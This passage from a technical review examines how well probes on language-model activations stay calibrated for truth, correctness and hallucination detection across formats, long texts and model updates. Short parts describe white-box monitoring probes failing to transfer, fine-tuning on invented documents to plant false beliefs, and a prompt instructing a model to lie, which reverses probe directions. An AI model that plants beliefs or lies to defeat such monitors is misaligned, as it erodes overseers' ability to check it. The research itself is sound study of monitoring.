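- a difference-of-means probe
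- a linear support vector machine (SVM) with Platt scaling

In a control experiment on statements about animals, probes on the language model with random weights had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the model with its trained weights.

The MMLU data consisted of 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects. Every question was paired with its right answer and one wrong answer. Each text contained the question, all four options and a line such as "Answer: B", so the last token was the letter. For TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B generated 20 answers to each question. Some prompts also contained other questions with their answers as worked examples. The probes were trained without labelled questions.

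Worked examples generally helped the probes rank right answers above wrong ones. This held on MMLU even when three of the five examples had wrong answers, so the probes seem to respond mainly to the final question and answer. However, the examples improved calibration only for the SVM probe on TriviaQA. Bao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second model, Mistral-7B.

The SVM probe ranked answers best and was the best calibrated of the four. Bao and colleagues credit both its direction and its Platt scaling, which they fitted by cross-validation on the training statements. The other three probes had no Platt scaling, so the comparison can't separate its benefit from that of the SVM.

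On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Bao and colleagues varied only whether the prompt listed "Yes" and "No" as options. Listing them generally helped the probes on Llama-3.1-8B classify answers, but on Mistral-7B it worsened both accuracy and calibration. Adding a worked example raised the accuracy of the logistic and perceptron probes on Llama-3.1-8B but worsened their calibration.

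Bao and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains such cases. But under the normal model used earlier for new subjects, moving the classes further apart would make the scores underconfident. If the scores became overconfident, their spread or offset must also have changed. Bao and colleagues also plotted calibration curves for BoolQ with the options listed. The curve for Bürger and colleagues' probe, which uses two truth directions, resembled that of the difference-of-means probe.

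Probes trained on MMLU itself generally had a lower AUROC on held-out MMLU answers than the probes trained on statements. This may be because the MMLU probes had too little training data, with about 4,000 answers across 57 difficult subjects for 4,096 activation entries.

The results on the two question sets are not directly comparable. Every MMLU question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a probe that only recognizes hard questions would have an AUROC of 0.50. The same probe could do well on TriviaQA, where most answers to a hard question are wrong. Recognizing hard questions can account for much of a probe's success. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, AUROC among answers to the same question was about 0.65 for both models, 0.07 to 0.24 below the overall AUROC depending on the dataset.

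The base rates also made good calibration more likely, because half of the MMLU answers and 55% of the TriviaQA answers were correct, close to the even balance typical of truth datasets.

### Selective answering

Bao and colleagues used the SVM probe to filter the TriviaQA answers, keeping the 80.3% that scored above 0.5. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
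|---|---|---|
| Kept | 93% | 65% |
| Removed | 7% | 35% |

The filter removes few right answers but keeps most wrong ones. About 20% of the answers it removes are right. A higher cutoff would remove more wrong answers. If the probe were perfectly calibrated, at least 80% of the answers kept at a cutoff of 0.8 would be right, apart from sampling error. A cutoff of 0.5 would guarantee only 50%, so the measured accuracy of 64.1% is compatible with good calibration but is weak evidence for it.

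### From one format to another

Kapoor and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between formats. Their correctness probe was a small neural network that took last-layer activations as input after the model had processed a question and a proposed answer. They trained it on about 20,000 answers from 16 datasets, in either multiple-choice or open-ended form, and tested it on MMLU in both forms. The probe did not generalize well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, and transfer in the other direction was easier.

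They also trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the language model's activations. The adapters transferred well. On open-ended questions, adapters trained on multiple-choice answers even did better than a probe trained on open-ended answers. The fixed activations were therefore already hard to use in the open-ended format, so poor transfer explains only part of the probe's poor result.

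Another experiment suggests why a probe might depend on question format. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original labels. A classifier trained with adapters could then learn only which questions tended to get wrong answers, yet it performed about as well as the ordinary probe. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing specific to the tested model, also worked about as well as its activations. Error rates learned this way would be too low for open-ended questions, where the model makes more mistakes.

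We can estimate this offset from the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B in the table above. If only the base rate changed, from 64.4% to 30.1%, each logit would have to fall by 1.44, and a score of 0.70 would become 0.36. Kapoor and colleagues used temperature scaling, which cannot remove an offset. The real change is also unlikely to be pure label shift, because removing the options changes the text the model processes.

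Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each format, so their results show how well calibrated a classifier can be without transfer between formats. Their method nudges the last-layer activation of each answer token in the direction that makes the token less likely. A small network then predicts correctness from 75 features that describe how the model's output responds. The table shows averages over the 57 MMLU subjects.

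| Model | AUROC, multiple choice | AUROC, open-ended | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.065 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.063 | 0.087 |

Open-ended answers were clearly harder to rank, even though the questions were the same. The ECE figures are less informative because most subjects have only 100 to 400 questions, and for evenly spread scores the noise floor averaged over the subjects is about 0.07. Open-ended scores may also be less extreme, which raises the floor, so we can't conclude that calibration was worse for open-ended answers.

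The open-ended classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was also tested on new datasets. In its training data, 49.5% of the answers were correct, compared with only 30.1% on MMLU. If its scores had still averaged about 0.50, ECE would have been close to 0.20 or higher. The measured ECE was 0.080, so the scores must have fallen along with accuracy. Calibration can therefore persist despite a sizeable change of dataset when the format stays the same and the training data are varied.

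The length of the answer options may also matter. On HellaSwag, whose options are much longer than those in the training data, Miao and colleagues' method gave only the second-best improvement in the calibration of a model's output probabilities. They suspect that the longer options are the reason, although HellaSwag also differs from the training data in other ways.

### The same answer in a different prompt

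A prompt can change measured confidence even if the question, answer and label stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026) showed this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* for output confidence rather than probes. For five models and four question datasets, they computed the probability each model gave to its own answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and then repeated the calculation with different text before the answer.

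| Measure, averaged over 20 combinations of model and dataset | After the bare question | After the prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |

The average ECE hardly changed, but the direction of the miscalibration reversed in most combinations. After the bare question, the mean score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and after the original prompt it was above accuracy in all 20. Within a single combination, ECE changed by 0.287 on average. AUROC rose, so the prompt also changed the ranking of the answers by score.

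Most of the effect came from the instructions. In an intermediate version, Kim and Kang asked for a short guess, without mentioning confidence. This raised the mean score from 0.19 to 0.56 and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply made little difference.

The grading rule affected measured calibration even though the scores stayed the same. By default, Kim and Kang accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or a reference answer contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy on three of the datasets from 49.3% to 38.7%. This usually made scores that had been too low look better calibrated and scores that had been too high look worse.

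Kim and Kang also asked the science and MMLU questions in multiple-choice form. With this format, changing the prompt altered ECE by only 0.071 on average, or 0.027 excluding one unusually sensitive model. The change was small partly because the baseline multiple-choice prompt already told the model to reply with only a letter. For free-text answers, ECE changed by 0.113 when the baseline prompt asked for a short guess.

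Probes may be just as sensitive to the prompt, since an activation also depends on all the earlier text. Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Answer:" after a statement worsened a truth probe's ranking at some layers, but they did not measure calibration. Changing the prompt can undo recalibration of output confidence. Kim and Kang fitted Platt scaling with the original prompt and applied it with the bare question. The resulting Brier score was 0.128 worse than with a correction fitted with the bare question.

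## From short answers to claims in long texts

On a trivia question, a probe scores one answer. A biography or a medical explanation contains dozens of claims, often with true and false ones in the same sentence, so one score for the whole text does not show which claims to check. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) observes that recent methods for training models to state calibrated confidence mostly produce one value per response.

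### Why long texts are harder

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) collected 76,849 long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, extracted every verifiable detail and checked it with web searches. The average answer contained 65 details, of which 42 were supported, 15 were not, and 8 could not be settled. The prompts asked for as many specifics as possible, so ordinary answers probably contain fewer.

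Errors also tend to occur in runs. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) measured this on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that six language models wrote from source documents. In these texts, 5.6% of the words were hallucinated, meaning they contradicted the source or had no support in it. The word after a hallucinated one was also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported one.

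Because errors are rare, even a score of 0.056 assigned to every word would have a Brier score of only 0.053. Errors also cluster, which reduces the effective sample size. If each word's label depended only on the label before it, 1,000 words would carry about as much information about the hallucination rate as 55 independent ones. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole texts.

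Each activation also depends on all the text before it. The same date produces different activations in the opening sentence and after 500 words, and by then the model may be building on its own earlier mistakes. A probe fitted on short answers was not trained on such activations.

Finally, no answer key exists for free text, so the labels come from automated fact-checking, which makes mistakes of its own.

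### Labelling and detecting hallucinated entities

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinations while a model is still writing. They looked for false entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, instead of false claims. An entity corresponds to specific tokens in the text, but extracting a claim usually means rewording it, which loses that link.

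Obeso and colleagues generated texts from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and from a set ten times as large that they wrote. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, marked the entities in each text and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They treated entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. An entity had to be correct in its sentence, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery counted as an error. The median entity was 5 tokens long, and about one in ten was longer than 13.

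Their linear probe reads each token's activation near the end of the model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A score near 1 means "hallucinated", the opposite direction from a truth probe. Every token in an entity gets the entity's label, and all other tokens get 0. This is a crude rule, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

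(1 − ω) · Σ w_i · CE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ CE(y_s, max p_i).

CE is the cross-entropy penalty. The first sum runs over tokens, with a weight w_i of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second runs over entities and applies the penalty only to the highest token score in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later focuses on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

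A second version, the LoRA probe, adds low-rank adapters to the layers below the probe. The adapters also change what the model writes, and without a constraint they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities prevented this loss and reduced the probe's AUROC by less than 0.01.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The baselines are perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's repeated answers vary in meaning.

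| Test data | Best baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long texts) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not in training) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics, not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar on long texts, but on TriviaQA plain entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. On Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, linear probes scored 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact, and LoRA probes scored 0.87 to 0.89.

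These figures exaggerate how much easier short answers are. Obeso and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. This removes the uncertain cases, which are the hardest to rank and for which a score near 0.5 would be right.

Obeso and colleagues tested transfer by training linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short answers or long texts. On short answers, probes trained on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short answers. On long texts, probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long texts, however many training examples they had. They attribute the asymmetry to the data, since the probes were otherwise identical. Long texts contain many types of entity at many positions, including some near the start, so short answers may resemble part of the long-text training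 data. But the two datasets also differ in subject, labeling method and whether uncertain questions were removed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

### Evidence on calibration

Obeso and colleagues report AUROC and recall at a 10% false positive rate, but no calibration error. Later work has mostly used similar measures. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses LongFact annotations to compare linear and nonlinear probes by AUROC, recall, precision and accuracy. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly reports precision, recall and F1, which combines the two, at a fixed threshold.

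One experiment by Obeso and colleagues nevertheless gives indirect evidence about calibration. They used LoRA probes to filter answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and withheld an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. If the highest token score were a calibrated probability of error, at least half of the remaining answers would be right.

| Model | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy of remaining answers |
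|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.5% | 11.3% |

For Qwen, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.5 were wrong, so the scores were far too low. The ranking was still useful, because filtering by score doubled accuracy. A likely cause of the low scores is the base rate, since nearly all of Qwen's answers were wrong before filtering, a far higher share than one would expect among the entities in a long text.

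The best evidence of good calibration on long texts comes from Prasad and colleagues. They used one probe to find entities and another to score each entity as a whole. They report that their probes are well calibrated on validation data, where the scoring probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In use, they flagged entities that scored at least 0.7, and 85% to 88% of these were hallucinated. This is consistent with good calibration, which would give at least 70%. The probes caught only 56% to 61% of all hallucinations, but this does not indicate miscalibration, because even with calibrated scores, some hallucinated entities can fall below the cutoff.

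### Turning token scores into a claim score

A token-level probe gives several scores for each claim, which are usually combined by taking the maximum, the mean or the last token's score. Obeso and colleagues use the maximum, which catches an error confined to one token but rises with the length of the span. Suppose a claim has a 12% chance of being false, which corresponds to a logit of −2, and each token's logit is −2 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average highest logit converted into a score.

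| Tokens in the span | Maximum, independent noise | Maximum, noise correlated at 0.9 | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

A text with more tokens is more likely to contain one that scores high by chance. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so real probes probably fall between the two middle columns. The last row matters because Obeso and colleagues score a mathematics solution by its highest token score.

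Their training loss partly compensates, because it fits the maximum directly to the labels. This corrects the average score over the training spans, but short spans may still score too low and long ones too high. Some increase with length may be justified, because many of the longest spans are whole phrases that the labeller marked when it could not attribute an error to one entity. Separate reliability diagrams for short and long spans would show how much of the increase is justified.

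The mean avoids this inflation but dilutes errors. If the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, the maximum is 0.90 and the mean is 0.28. The last token's score is also 0.90 here, but it could be low if the claim continued with a correct place of birth. The last token's score can reflect the whole claim and does not grow with length. For entropy, though, the last token is a poor choice. Itkin cites a finding by Snel and Oh that entropy detects the first token of a hallucination with an AUROC near 0.8 and later tokens hardly better than chance.

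Prasad and colleagues avoid fixed rules. Their scoring probe is an attention probe that gives each entity one score, and they train it by comparing that score directly with the entity's label.

### From claims to a whole text

Multiplying the claims' probabilities of being true gives the probability that the whole text is correct only if the claims are independent, and errors in one text usually are not. Suppose 80% of a model's texts are on familiar topics, and 99% of the claims in them are true. In the other 20% of texts, 54% of claims are true. Across all texts, 90% of claims are true, so a probe that gives every claim a 0.90 probability of being true is calibrated. For texts with ten claims, the product is 0.35, but the actual share without an error is 0.72 because the errors are concentrated in a few texts.

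We can conclude from the individual probabilities only that the probability of all the claims being true lies between 0 and 0.90, by the bounds for conjunctions. To calculate it exactly, we would multiply the probabilities of each claim given that all the earlier ones are true. A probe's scores don't give us these conditional probabilities, because they depend on the earlier text but not on whether that text is true.

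Multiplying the probabilities of individual claims also magnifies small calibration errors. With 65 independent claims, a probability of 0.95 for each gives a probability of 0.04 that all are true, while 0.97 for each gives 0.14.

Adding probabilities, unlike multiplying them, doesn't require the claims to be independent. The sum of calibrated error probabilities equals the expected number of false claims. In the example, this is 1 per text, which is the correct average even though 72% of texts have no false claims. Estimating a probability for the whole text requires labels for whole texts. Alternatively, conformal methods, covered later, can remove doubtful claims until the rest meet a chosen error rate.

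### Confidence probes on reasoning traces

In a chain of reasoning, later steps build on earlier ones, and usually only the final answer has a label. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues studied 144,000 reasoning traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. Their confidence probe is a small transformer that reads activations at one position per step, from two layers. They trained it by giving every step the label of the final answer, so the ideal score at a step is the probability that the trace will end correctly, not that the step is valid.

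On problems held out from training, the probe was well calibrated at the final step even before temperature scaling.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUROC of a classifier that uses only features of the text | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ECE before temperature scaling | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.010 | 0.009 |

With roughly 43,000 held-out traces per run and ten bins, the noise floor is about 0.005, so these small errors are measurable. The result covers only new problems from the same sources, so it doesn't show how well calibration holds under a larger shift.

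Subhnil and colleagues then asked what kinds of failure the probe detects. They cut off each incorrect trace at various steps, had the model continue it 8 or 16 times, and counted the correct answers. They classed a trace as missed if the probe's final score was at least 0.5.

| Kind of failure | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations almost never succeed, even from the start | 72% | 80% |
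| Continuations succeed until one step ruins the trace | 71% | 81% |
| Continuations still succeed late in the trace | 49% | 47% |

A well-calibrated probe can have these miss rates because only 17% to 20% of all traces were wrong. If 1,000 traces each score 0.80 and 200 of them are wrong, the scores are calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.5 misses all 200.

The scores were no better at showing where a trace went wrong. Qwen3-8B's score was only 0.005 lower at the step that ruined the trace than at other steps in similar positions, and Qwen3-4B's score had no detectable difference. Even a probe trained to locate that step did not beat a rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. The rule works fairly well because these steps tend to come late. For Qwen3-4B, it came within two steps of the right one in 46.9% of traces, compared with 46.3% for the probe. Averaging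 five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only with one of two training settings.

The activations may contain more information than these probes recovered. Because of an indexing problem, the probes read each step up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half the traces the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels for the ruinous step are also noisy. If a continuation has a 20% chance of success, eight independent attempts all fail 17% of the time, which makes a recoverable trace look unrecoverable.

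### How wrong labels distort a reliability diagram

To check their automated labels, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labeller found 80.6% of them and missed the rest because it never marked them as entities. It correctly labelled every planted error that it did mark. It also flagged 15.8% of the correct entities as hallucinated. In a separate check on 50 real entities, a human agreed with 84% of the labels (95% confidence interval roughly 71% to 92%).

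Let a be the share of true entities that the labeller flags and m the share of false ones it misses. If a share q of the entities in a bin are false, and labelling errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, the diagram shows

measured share = a + (1 − a − m) · q.

The next table applies this to a probe whose scores are perfectly calibrated to the facts. The middle column covers only marked entities, where m is 0. The last column covers all the text, so missed errors count as correct.

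| Score and true share of errors | Measured share, marked entities | Measured share, all text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

For marked entities, the scores look too low, especially at the bottom of the scale. For all text, low scores look too low and high scores too high, so the probe appears overconfident. If the scores were evenly spread, the ECE would be 0.08 to 0.09 in both cases, even though the probe has no real error.

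The opposite problem arises if we train and test a probe on the same kind of noisy labels. The reliability curve can then lie exactly on the diagonal, but a score of 0.24 means that the labeller would flag 24% of entities with that score, when only 10% are false. The base rate also depends on how we label unverifiable entities. In Prasad and colleagues' data, counting them as hallucinated would raise it from 23% to 35%. AUROC can change little when the labels change. When Obeso and colleagues replaced the labels on 224 test texts with those of a stronger model, it changed by only about 0.01.

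If we know a and m, we can solve the formula for q and redraw the diagram. But this assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the scores, which is doubtful. If 20% of entities were false and the labeller flagged 15.8% of the true ones at random, even a perfect ranking would have an AUROC of only 0.81 against its labels. Obeso and colleagues' best probe reached 0.90 on LongFact. With random flags, about 40% of the entities would have to be false for a probe to score that high. If fewer are false, either the labeller makes fewer mistakes on real texts than on the planted errors, or the probe partly predicts which true entities the labeller will flag. Obscure facts, for example, could be both hard to verify online and unfamiliar to the model. In that case the formula would correct some bins too much and others too little, and only careful human checks within each score range would reveal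 the true shares.

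## Applying a probe after the model has changed

In the examples so far, the text changed but the language model stayed the same. Developers also update and replace models, and refitting a probe each time takes new activations and often new labels. If we keep the old probe, its logit becomes w·h′ + b, where h′ is the new model's activation. The direction w may no longer separate the classes, and all the logits may shift. For a correctness probe, the labels may also change, because the new model may answer the same questions differently.

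Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% but hardly moves its activations at the end of each question. A correctness probe calibrated before the update still gives an average score of about 0.60, which is 0.20 too low. This is concept shift, because the same activation now corresponds to a higher chance of a correct answer. Methods that estimate the base rate from unlabelled scores can't detect the change, since the scores have barely changed, and conformal guarantees, covered later, no longer apply. A truth probe doesn't have this problem because its labels don't depend on the model.

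*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions. The base version of Apertus, an open model, answered "False" to almost everything in a balanced set of negated geographic statements, so it was right about half the time. After the model was fine-tuned on example dialogues, the AUROC of its answers rose from 0.27 to 1. New probes fitted to each version separated true from false statements perfectly.

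| What changes | Direction | Offset | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Meaningless without a map between the models | Meaningless without a map | Becomes the new model's accuracy |
| Fine-tuning or another update | Usually similar, but rotated | Can shift | Changes with accuracy |
| Precision or system prompt | Can weaken, or reverse if the prompt asks for lies | Rarely measured | Falls if the model lies or loses accuracy |
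| Author of the text, with a fixed reading model | Stays the same | Can shift with writing style | Depends on the author |

### A different architecture

Two separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, even if their activations have the same number of entries. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. Probes trained on one model and applied to the other had an average AUROC of 0.48 on trivia tasks, compared with 0.97 on their own model. Recalibration can't fix a ranking that is at chance level. Describing each activation by its similarity to the activations of 300 reference texts raised the AUROC between models to 0.94.

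Another approach is to run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map from the new model's activations h_B to the old model's activations h_A. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives the new weights from this map. If h_A ≈ M·h_B + c, substituting into the old probe gives

w·(M·h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b).

The new probe therefore has weights Mᵀw and intercept w·c + b. Omitting w·c would shift every logit. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe transferred from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model.

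An imperfect map can make the scores overconfident even if the intercept is right. Suppose the old probe was calibrated, and its logits differ from the mapped ones by a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A mapped logit of 2 gives a score of 0.88, but averaging over the error gives a probability of 0.78. A mapped correctness probe also predicts whether the old model would be right, rather than the new one.

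### Fine-tuned and distilled versions

Truth probes usually keep their accuracy when developers turn a base model into a chat model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted difference-of-means probes on Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to two post-trained versions. On six sets of statements, these probes were between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes fitted to the post-trained version. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that their probe was 5 points more accurate on a fine-tuned copy of a model than on the original.

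A probe can become more accurate after the model changes and still lose its calibration. On statements about cities, Du and colleagues' probe trained on the base model was 81% accurate on that model and 96% accurate on the instruction-tuned one. A probe calibrated on the base model would probably be underconfident on the instruction-tuned model, because the classes are further apart there.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) distinguished changes in direction from changes at the cutoff. The probes detected harmful requests, not false statements. Tsatsos fitted them on four base models and applied them to chat versions of those models and to distilled reasoning models, which are the same bases fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35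 degrees, but AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027.

In a simple model with two round clouds of activations, the old probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes after a rotation of 30 degrees. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98%, more than the simple model predicts for their rotations. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the scores.

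The cutoff was less stable. On a second set of requests, probes trained on the base model and applied to it wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these requests on the distilled models, although AUROC changed by at most 0.042. This pattern is consistent with an upward shift in the logits.

A probe's transfer also depends on where it reads the activation. Laubrock tested probes that tell human writing from AI writing across six pairs of base and post-trained models. Probes that read the text itself lost little when transferred, but many of them separated the classes so easily that a loss would have been hard to detect. Probes that read the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, lost much more in the upper layers, on average 0.7 to 1.9 units of d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard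 deviations. For normally distributed scores, a fall in d′ from 2.5 to 1.5 lowers AUROC from 0.96 to 0.86. Correctness probes often read activations just before the answer, so they may be more vulnerable to post-training than truth probes that read a bare statement.

Post-training can also change how a model combines a fact with a negation. Laubrock refitted a probe on simple affirmative statements at each stage of training and tested it on negated ones. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.18 to 0.69 for OLMo 2 and from 0.16 to 0.98 for Apertus.

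Some probes transfer between pre-training checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's task performance. One type, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while another type's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

### Truth probes after training on invented documents

Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model on synthetic documents to give it a false belief. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used truth probes to check for side effects of this fine-tuning. They fitted logistic probes to the unmodified model's activations on 1,600 factual statements, then applied the same probes to fine-tuned copies. The test statements were about whether people, places, companies and other things exist, and the fine-tuning documents did not mention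 any of them.

The study compared two fine-tuning methods. One trains the chat model directly. The other, called grafting, trains the base model and then adds the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

| Measure | Unmodified | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, mean score of real things | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, mean score of made-up things | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
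| Qwen3-14B, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gap between the two means | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The AUROC figures compare real things with a combined group of made-up and famous fictional ones. With direct training, the gap on Llama shrank by more than half but AUROC fell by only 0.02, so the probability scale changed far more than the ranking. On Qwen, the ranking worsened too, even though the average score for real and made-up things together fell from 0.61 to 0.55, closer to the true share of 0.52. An average that matches the base rate therefore doesn't show that a probe still works.

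Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may shift the probes' calibration, but they check this only by measuring AUROC on factual statements. The average AUROC was 0.96 to 1.00 in the main experiments. They had probably used the same statements to fit the probes, since the AUROC on them is 1.000 for the unmodified models. On kinds of statement left out of probe training, the average AUROC for the unmodified models was 0.95 to 0.97.

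Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, together with their negations. They then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on one of four sets of documents that made incompatible claims about what mainly motivates people who use AI, such as helping others or exploiting them. The claim each copy was trained on projected further towards "true" on the original direction than the competing claims did.

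At most one of the four claims can be right, so at least three copies ranked a false claim highest. The direction evidently still responded to what the models had learned, but this made it a less reliable guide to the facts. The study reports average projections, not probabilities. Comparing claims within one copy also cancels any offset that affects them all equally, so the results don't show whether such an offset occurred.

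### Models fine-tuned on wrong answers

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used low-rank adapters to fine-tune two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then trained new probes to tell the two copies' activations apart, rather than reusing any from the original model. These probes were near-perfect, reaching an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the five models.

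Such early separation suggests that the probes use cues other than truth. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of the model on random data. Probes distinguished the copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards, so fine-tuning leaves a recognizable trace even when the data are unrelated to correctness.

Zolfaghari argues that this trace is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the two directions are almost perpendicular. But the control trace came from a different pair of copies, and each pair may have its own trace. Wording also seems to affect the new probes' results. Activations from the unmodified models already separated the two sets of texts with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84, and rewording the questions lowered the new probes' AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59.

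The curves in the reliability diagrams lie close to the diagonal, but the diagrams cover only the original wording. When a probe separates the classes perfectly, scores near 0 and 1 are automatically well calibrated. The labels also distinguish the two copies and their answers, so the diagrams can't show whether an existing truth probe would stay calibrated after fine-tuning.

### Numerical precision and system prompts

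Running the same weights at a different numerical precision changes the activations slightly. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) accidentally fitted probes at one precision and used them at another, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Adding the same offset to every score would not change AUROC, so the mismatch must have changed how the probes ranked examples. They did not report its effect on calibration.

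A system prompt, which gives a model general instructions before the user's text, can have a much larger effect. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) tested one model on true-false questions under a prompt that asked for honesty and a prompt that asked for lies. Many probes transferred well between the prompts in early layers. After about layer 23, transfer accuracy fell as low as 10%, and the weights of probes fitted under the two prompts pointed in opposite directions. For a correctness probe, the base rate of correct answers would also be much lower under the lying prompt, because a model that follows it answers wrongly.

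The effects of prompt changes and weight changes on a probe can also add up. Nutter and colleagues' probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the unmodified Qwen3-14B under three system-prompt settings. AUROC fell to 0.87–0.90 on the directly trained copies under the same settings.

The next table shows what the main studies measured.

| Study | Was the probe carried over? | Measures |
|---|---|---|
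| Du and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy |
| Tsatsos | Yes | AUROC and share flagged at a cutoff |
| Laubrock | Some carried over, others refitted | Class separation (d′) |
| Nutter and colleagues | Yes | AUROC and mean scores |
| Kumar, Eilender and Anderson | Yes | Mean projections |
| Zolfaghari | No | AUROC and reliability diagrams |

None of these studies reports a calibration error for a carried-over probe.

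### One reading model for many authors

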